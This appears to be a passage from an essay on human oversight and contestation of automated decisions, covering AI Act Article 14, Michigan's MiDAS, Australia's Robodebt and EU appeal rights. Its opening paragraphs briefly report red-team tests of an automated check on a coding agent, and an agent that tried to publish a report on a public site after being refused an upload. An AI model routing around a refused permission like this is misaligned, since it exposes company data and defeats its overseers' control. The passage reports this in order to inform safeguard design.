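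An automatic limit and the software it restrains may have different operators. For example, an exchange is responsible for its circuit breaker and a trading firm for its programs, so each has some reason to watch the other. Anthropic runs both Claude Code and the automated check on it, which makes outside tests especially valuable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the share that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

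Operators also have to define limits by the effect they want to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents tend to look for another route when someone refuses them permission. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. Banning one website would not have been enough to keep company data inside the company.

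### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to Knight's router. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
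- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

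These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The two articles cover noticing, understanding, stopping and authority, which is more than many of the policies in Green's survey do. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is the weakest part. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

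An organisation could measure this by planting known errors and counting how many its staff find, much as Anthropic did. Airports already insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures baggage screeners see. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so staff should learn soon afterwards which errors were planted. The organisation must also keep the planted errors from affecting real cases.

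## How affected people can challenge decisions

Even agency staff who are well trained and tested will miss some wrong decisions. The person affected is often the first to notice, because she knows things about her own life that the software and the official don't.

*Contestation* is a procedure by which affected people can challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and obtain a change or a remedy. A complaint is weaker because whoever receives it can reject it, as Air Canada did with Moffatt's. Consent does not remove the need for contestation. Someone who lets software assess her loan application has not agreed to accept its mistakes, and someone who needs unemployment benefit can hardly refuse such an assessment.

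People can be given an explanation of a decision without being given a way to contest it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling people what change in their circumstances would have led to a different result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent her the money if she earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is very useful if she does earn £45,000 and the bank has the wrong figure. If the figure is right but she thinks the bank gives income too much weight, the explanation tells her how to qualify next time but doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise concludes that explanations alone do not satisfy a right to contest.

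### What a challenge needs

For one person to challenge one decision successfully, five things have to happen:

1. **Notice.** She learns that there has been a decision, and how and by when she can object.
2. **Reasons.** She learns enough about the grounds to answer them.
3. **Review.** Someone with the power to change the result looks at the case afresh.
4. **Correction.** The organisation changes the result everywhere it has had an effect, and changes the rule if the rule was at fault.
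5. **Remedy.** She gets back what she lost.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a single failure defeats the challenge. An excellent tribunal is no help to someone who never received the letter. Even if each of the five steps works for nine people in ten, and the failures are unrelated, only about 59 percent of people with a good case will get through all of them (0.9⁵).

*Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, warns against giving every system the same process for challenging decisions and asks who should be able to challenge what. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, for example, could review a decision only if a statute allowed it to and the person appealing had a sufficient connection to the case. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that people need to know that a decision was automated, which an ordinary refusal letter may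 not mention.

### Technological due process

The US Constitution requires "due process" before the government takes someone's property, which generally means notice and a chance to be heard. In 2008, Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation was undermining both this protection and the safeguards on rulemaking. Agencies traditionally make rules in public, where anyone can comment, and then apply them to individuals, who can ask for a hearing. Software makes and applies rules at the same time, and can do so without public comment or a hearing.

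When programmers turn written policy into code, they have to settle questions the policy left open, and they sometimes change the policy without meaning to. Citron gives the example of Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Nobody had proposed those rules in public, and a claimant could not tell from a refusal that the code differed from the law.

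Hearings also become less reliable, because the official in charge may assume the computer is right. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails, test their software publicly, and require hearing officers to explain in detail how much they had relied on the software.

Later researchers have tried to build such safeguards in from the start, which Marco Almada calls "contestability by design". *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) describes this as involving a representative sample of the people concerned in designing a system, which should expose risks early and leave less to challenge later. This is sensible, and unemployed people might well have spotted the flaws in the two systems described next if they had helped design them. However, a claimant who receives a wrong decision still needs someone to review it.

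### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process claims and detect fraud. The state was short of money, and its auditor had found that the agency was missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

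MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other agencies. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit that took the claimants' allegations as true, describes one of MiDAS's rules. If someone had earned money at any time in a quarter but reported no income for one of its weeks, the software treated this as fraud. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in January, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for February and March. Her employer's quarterly report would show $6,000, and MiDAS would treat her reports as fraudulent.

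The system then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online agency account. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information but did not state why the agency suspected her. According to the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the agency's decision rules required a finding of fraud if she did not reply. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so many questionnaires went to people who had long since found work and stopped checking their accounts.

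Teddy Broe was one of two claimants whose experiences the Michigan Supreme Court described in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He had collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled that he had been ineligible, and it eventually demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. He did not see its messages because they went to an account he no longer used. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected the appeal as too late.

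Grant Bauserman did see his notice, which demanded $19,910, and he objected in time. The agency passed his case to the state's hearing service, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits. Both men got their money back that autumn.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Carr reports that by then lawyers for the accused had discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for its accusations. A federal settlement later made the change binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). After Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a full review, the state re-examined every fraud case from the period, which involved 49,910 people.

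*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that only 4,955 of the reviewed cases had gone through an appeal, while 62,784 had not. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In total, about 44,000 of the unappealed findings, or 70 percent, were wrong, and the appeal system had caught none of them.

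The agency says that in most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. So a reversal usually cleared someone of fraud and its penalties, but she may still have owed money. The 93 percent figure often given as the system's error rate comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The courts took much longer. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that taking people's property in the way the claimants alleged would violate a clearly established right to prior notice and a hearing. The trial court later refused to let the claimants sue as a group, which left four individuals. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the two remaining officials were immune from these four claims. The agency had sent all four claimants notices before it took any money, state law gave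 them several stages of appeal, and no earlier court decision had clearly found such an arrangement unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, and whether the notices had reached people was no longer part of the appeal.

Bauserman's group did better in the state courts. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process if they have no other adequate remedy. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

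About 3,000 people shared the settlement money. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything, or more, for the people they could represent within limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court. The decisive limit was probably the court's ruling that claimants must act within six months of losing their property. Someone who had not seen the first notice could easily miss that deadline too. The agency separately refunded more than $20.8 million after its own review.

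### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. It took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had declared while on benefits. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and lived on benefits until June. Averaging gives him A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so he seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits, when he earned nothing.

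LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the law required the government to establish what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. Robodebt in effect made recipients prove that they had no debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering the letters at all.

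The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at over 500,000. The larger figure may include people who received a demand but never paid.

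Unlike in Michigan, the reviewers found the error early. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in many individual cases that the department could not rely on averaging. The department did not change its method or appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions became public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department responsible for social security policy was thus "shielded from the adverse publicity" of losing so often.

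An official who had managed the branch handling appeals told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a reason to have somebody sort them, since the department needs to read only one ruling if dozens reject the same calculation.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it also conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It settled a group action the next year, repaying A$751 million and adding A$112 million in interest. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included a system for alerting the department to important tribunal decisions.

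The inquiry also led to more compensation. SBS reported that it uncovered evidence that senior officials had misused their powers, which led the claimants' lawyers to reopen the case. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

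| Step | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often went to online accounts that people no longer used | Letters went out, but some people were unable to respond |
| Reasons | The questionnaire did not state the grounds for suspicion | Recipients had to disprove a debt based on an average |
| Review | Several stages of appeal existed, but few people used them | The tribunal repeatedly rejected the method |
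| Correction | The agency took Bauserman's refund while his objection was pending | The department kept using the method on everyone else |
| Remedy | Refunds, then $20 million for about 3,000 people | Refunds and two settlements, with payments still to come |

MiDAS failed mainly at the first two steps and Robodebt mainly at the fourth. Michigan needed to tell people properly what it suspected them of, and Australia needed a rule that a department which keeps losing on the same point must either appeal or stop the practice. A better appeals tribunal would have done little for the people affected in either case.

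### European rights to challenge a decision

European law gives people a more explicit right to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefit agency, that law must include safeguards, so a claimant's rights depend largely on national legislation.

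The regulation gives little detail on how contesting should work, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have filled some of the gaps. The first concerned the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. It argued that only the banks made decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable to the applicant under Article 22, because a person was involved in the bank's decision and the agency had made none.

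The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

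The court tied this right to the right to contest, since people can hardly challenge a decision they do not understand. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had argued in 2017 that the regulation did not explicitly link the two, so the judgment makes a real difference. But the paper also raised a problem that remains. If the customer contests the decision and an employee makes a new one, the new decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer may lose her Article 22 rights against it. The SCHUFA judgment helps only if the employee again relied heavily on the score.

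In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies could then automate more decisions, but people would keep the right to contest them.

**Platform work.** The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, comes closest to covering all five steps. It protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for that decision and for some others, such as refusing payment, by the day they take effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights,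 the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or stopping its use.

Robodebt lacked that last duty. How well it works will depend on national enforcement, and a platform could meet the requirement for a human decision by having an employee approve hundreds of suspensions a day.

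The Digital Services Act (DSA) generally requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post, made it less visible because it breaks the rules, or suspended an account. Users then have at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the appeal. They can also go to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost, though its decisions do not bind the platform.

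According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since 2024, and the platforms have reversed about 30 percent of them. The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they overturned just over half of the decisions in the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Neither figure is an error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think they will win. The lack of an appeal doesn't show that a decision was sound, either. Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, while reviewers reversed 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The comparison is rough because the two groups of cases differ.

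The DSA also depends on the platform telling users that it has acted against them. In 2023 X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, making it harder to find in searches. He learned of this from other people, but most users whose posts are made less visible without notice will have nobody to tell them. A court in Amsterdam ruled in 2024 that X had broken the DSA by failing to explain the restriction properly.

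### When there is no individual decision to appeal

All these rights assume a decision about a particular person. A shopkeeper whose shop is on the fourth page of search results can ask for a correction if the search engine has mistaken it for a scam. But if the search engine has applied its ranking rule correctly, an individual appeal makes little sense, because moving his shop up would move another down. His objection may be that the rule favours large chains, which affects every shop in the rankings.

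Britain's emergency plan for electricity shortages divides most customers into lettered blocks that would lose power in turn. Exempting one household would shift the burden to others, and no one could hold a hearing during a shortage. People therefore have to challenge the plan itself beforehand, for instance over which hospitals it protects and whether it also protects people who use breathing machines at home. The AI Act will not help much, because its right to an explanation excludes infrastructure systems.

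Customers have even less to appeal when programs set prices. If two sellers' programs learn to keep prices high, no one has made a decision about any particular customer, and each customer may lose only a few euros. Customers then have to act together or rely on someone to act for them.

**Group actions** let people combine losses too small to sue over individually. If a million customers each overpaid by €4, none would hire a lawyer alone, but together they could claim €4 million. EU law lets approved organisations bring such cases for consumers, including under the GDPR and the DSA. But a group action requires someone to have broken the law, and companies whose pricing programs learn separately may not have done so. A court can also refuse to let people sue as a group. After the federal court refused the MiDAS claimants, their challenge to the whole system narrowed to a dispute about the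 forms that four people had received.

**Regulators** can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain, and can demand data that customers never see. This makes them the best route for challenging a ranking rule or a market-wide price effect, where the evidence is spread across millions of records. But regulators choose their own priorities, so affected people need some way to make them investigate.

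**Public inquiries** can establish why an organisation acted as it did. The Robodebt Royal Commission obtained legal advice and testimony that claimants did not have when they settled in 2020. But it reported almost four years after the government stopped using income averaging, and governments usually set up such inquiries only after a scandal.

**Audits** can find errors that nobody has reported. In Michigan, a review of old files identified about nine times as many wrong findings as there were cases resolved by appeal. This is probably the strongest argument for not relying only on individuals to challenge decisions. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, but they choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason not to upset them.

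A lawsuit or audit normally tests whether an organisation has followed the rules. A shopkeeper who thinks a search engine should give less weight to profit and more to small businesses is instead objecting to what the system is designed to achieve. For a public grid, a regulator or legislature can decide such a question after a consultation, but it is much less obvious who should decide it for a private search engine.

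### Lazar on justifying algorithmic power

The philosopher Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that the people subject to such a system should have a say in it. The paper mainly concerns software through which people deal with one another, such as search engines, social media, online marketplaces and the cloud services beneath them. Whoever designs or runs this software has power over its users, because they can change users' prospects, options, beliefs and desires. They also govern users by setting, applying and enforcing the rules for how users deal with each other.

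The argument starts from three values: freedom from wrongful interference, a society of equals, and people's ability to shape the terms on which they live together. Power threatens all three, so it needs a justification. Suppose Anna runs a marketplace where Ben, Carla and David sell their goods. Even if she runs it well, they are at risk if nothing prevents her from treating them badly tomorrow. If she alone decides what counts as running it well, they are not her equals, however kind she is. Anna therefore has to justify what she uses her power for, how she uses it, and what gives her the right to it.

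Lazar is unimpressed by Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts. Lazar thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures excellent, but objects that Facebook decided to create the board and the people it governs never authorised it.

Lazar also compares software with law. A law works largely because people know about it and choose to obey, so it has to be public, and people can break it openly in protest. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" because they come from the limits of law as a tool. Software, by contrast, can remove the option to disobey. Lazar imagines a virtual world where the program makes theft impossible. Its rulers would not need to announce any rules, and its inhabitants could not disobey them, but it would still be fair to ask what gave the rulers the right to decide. In Lazar's view, people must therefore be able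 to contest the rules themselves as well as particular judgements.

The argument is strongest where people cannot realistically leave. A seller who dislikes a small marketplace can try another, but a shop that vanishes from the dominant search engine may close. Lazar's category does not obviously include MiDAS or a grid's control software, because they do not connect people with one another. But Lazar holds that all power relations raise the same three questions, and a benefit agency has more direct power over a claimant than any search engine does.

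The demand for authorisation is the hardest part to put into practice. Lazar wants it to come from the affected community through democratic procedures, but the users of a global platform have no common parliament. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted and 88 percent of them opposed the changes, which included an end to such votes. The threshold was about 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. Most people probably do not want to spend their free time governing a website, though the high threshold and poor publicity may also have been to blame. Legislation by elected parliaments seems more promising, even though each covers only part of a platform's users.

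### Expertise, cost and gaming

People do not need to know engineering to have a view on whether a dialysis clinic should keep its power longer than a shopping centre. The public can decide such priorities and leave the method to engineers, who should explain the trade-offs of each choice. Critics of wider contestation can point out that most people know nothing about grid frequency or ranking models, and a popular vote on the current at which a line disconnects would be dangerous. But programmers also make policy when they fill gaps in their instructions, as Citron found in Colorado, so engineers need to report those choices as well.

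Cost is a more serious objection. A platform that makes billions of decisions cannot hold a hearing for each, and an agency that spends more on appeals has less for benefits. American courts weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its expense, and Citron noticed that this goes wrong when they look at one claimant at a time. Suppose a thorough examination of a program like MiDAS would cost $500,000. That is far more than one person's $8,000 debt could justify, but it comes to about $11 for each of the 44,000 wrong findings in Michigan that nobody appealed. Agencies can also save money by treating repeated successful appeals as evidence of a faulty rule and correcting every affected case without waiting for more appeals.

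Finally, people may use what they learn to cheat. If a search engine published its exact formula, spammers would use it to push honest shops further down the results. This justifies keeping some details secret, but a company can still publish its objectives and the overall effects on different kinds of shop, and show the formula to an auditor. A benefit agency can reasonably hide how it picks claims for inspection, but the risk of cheating doesn't justify hiding how it calculates a debt, because a claimant who studies the rules and meets them is entitled to the money.
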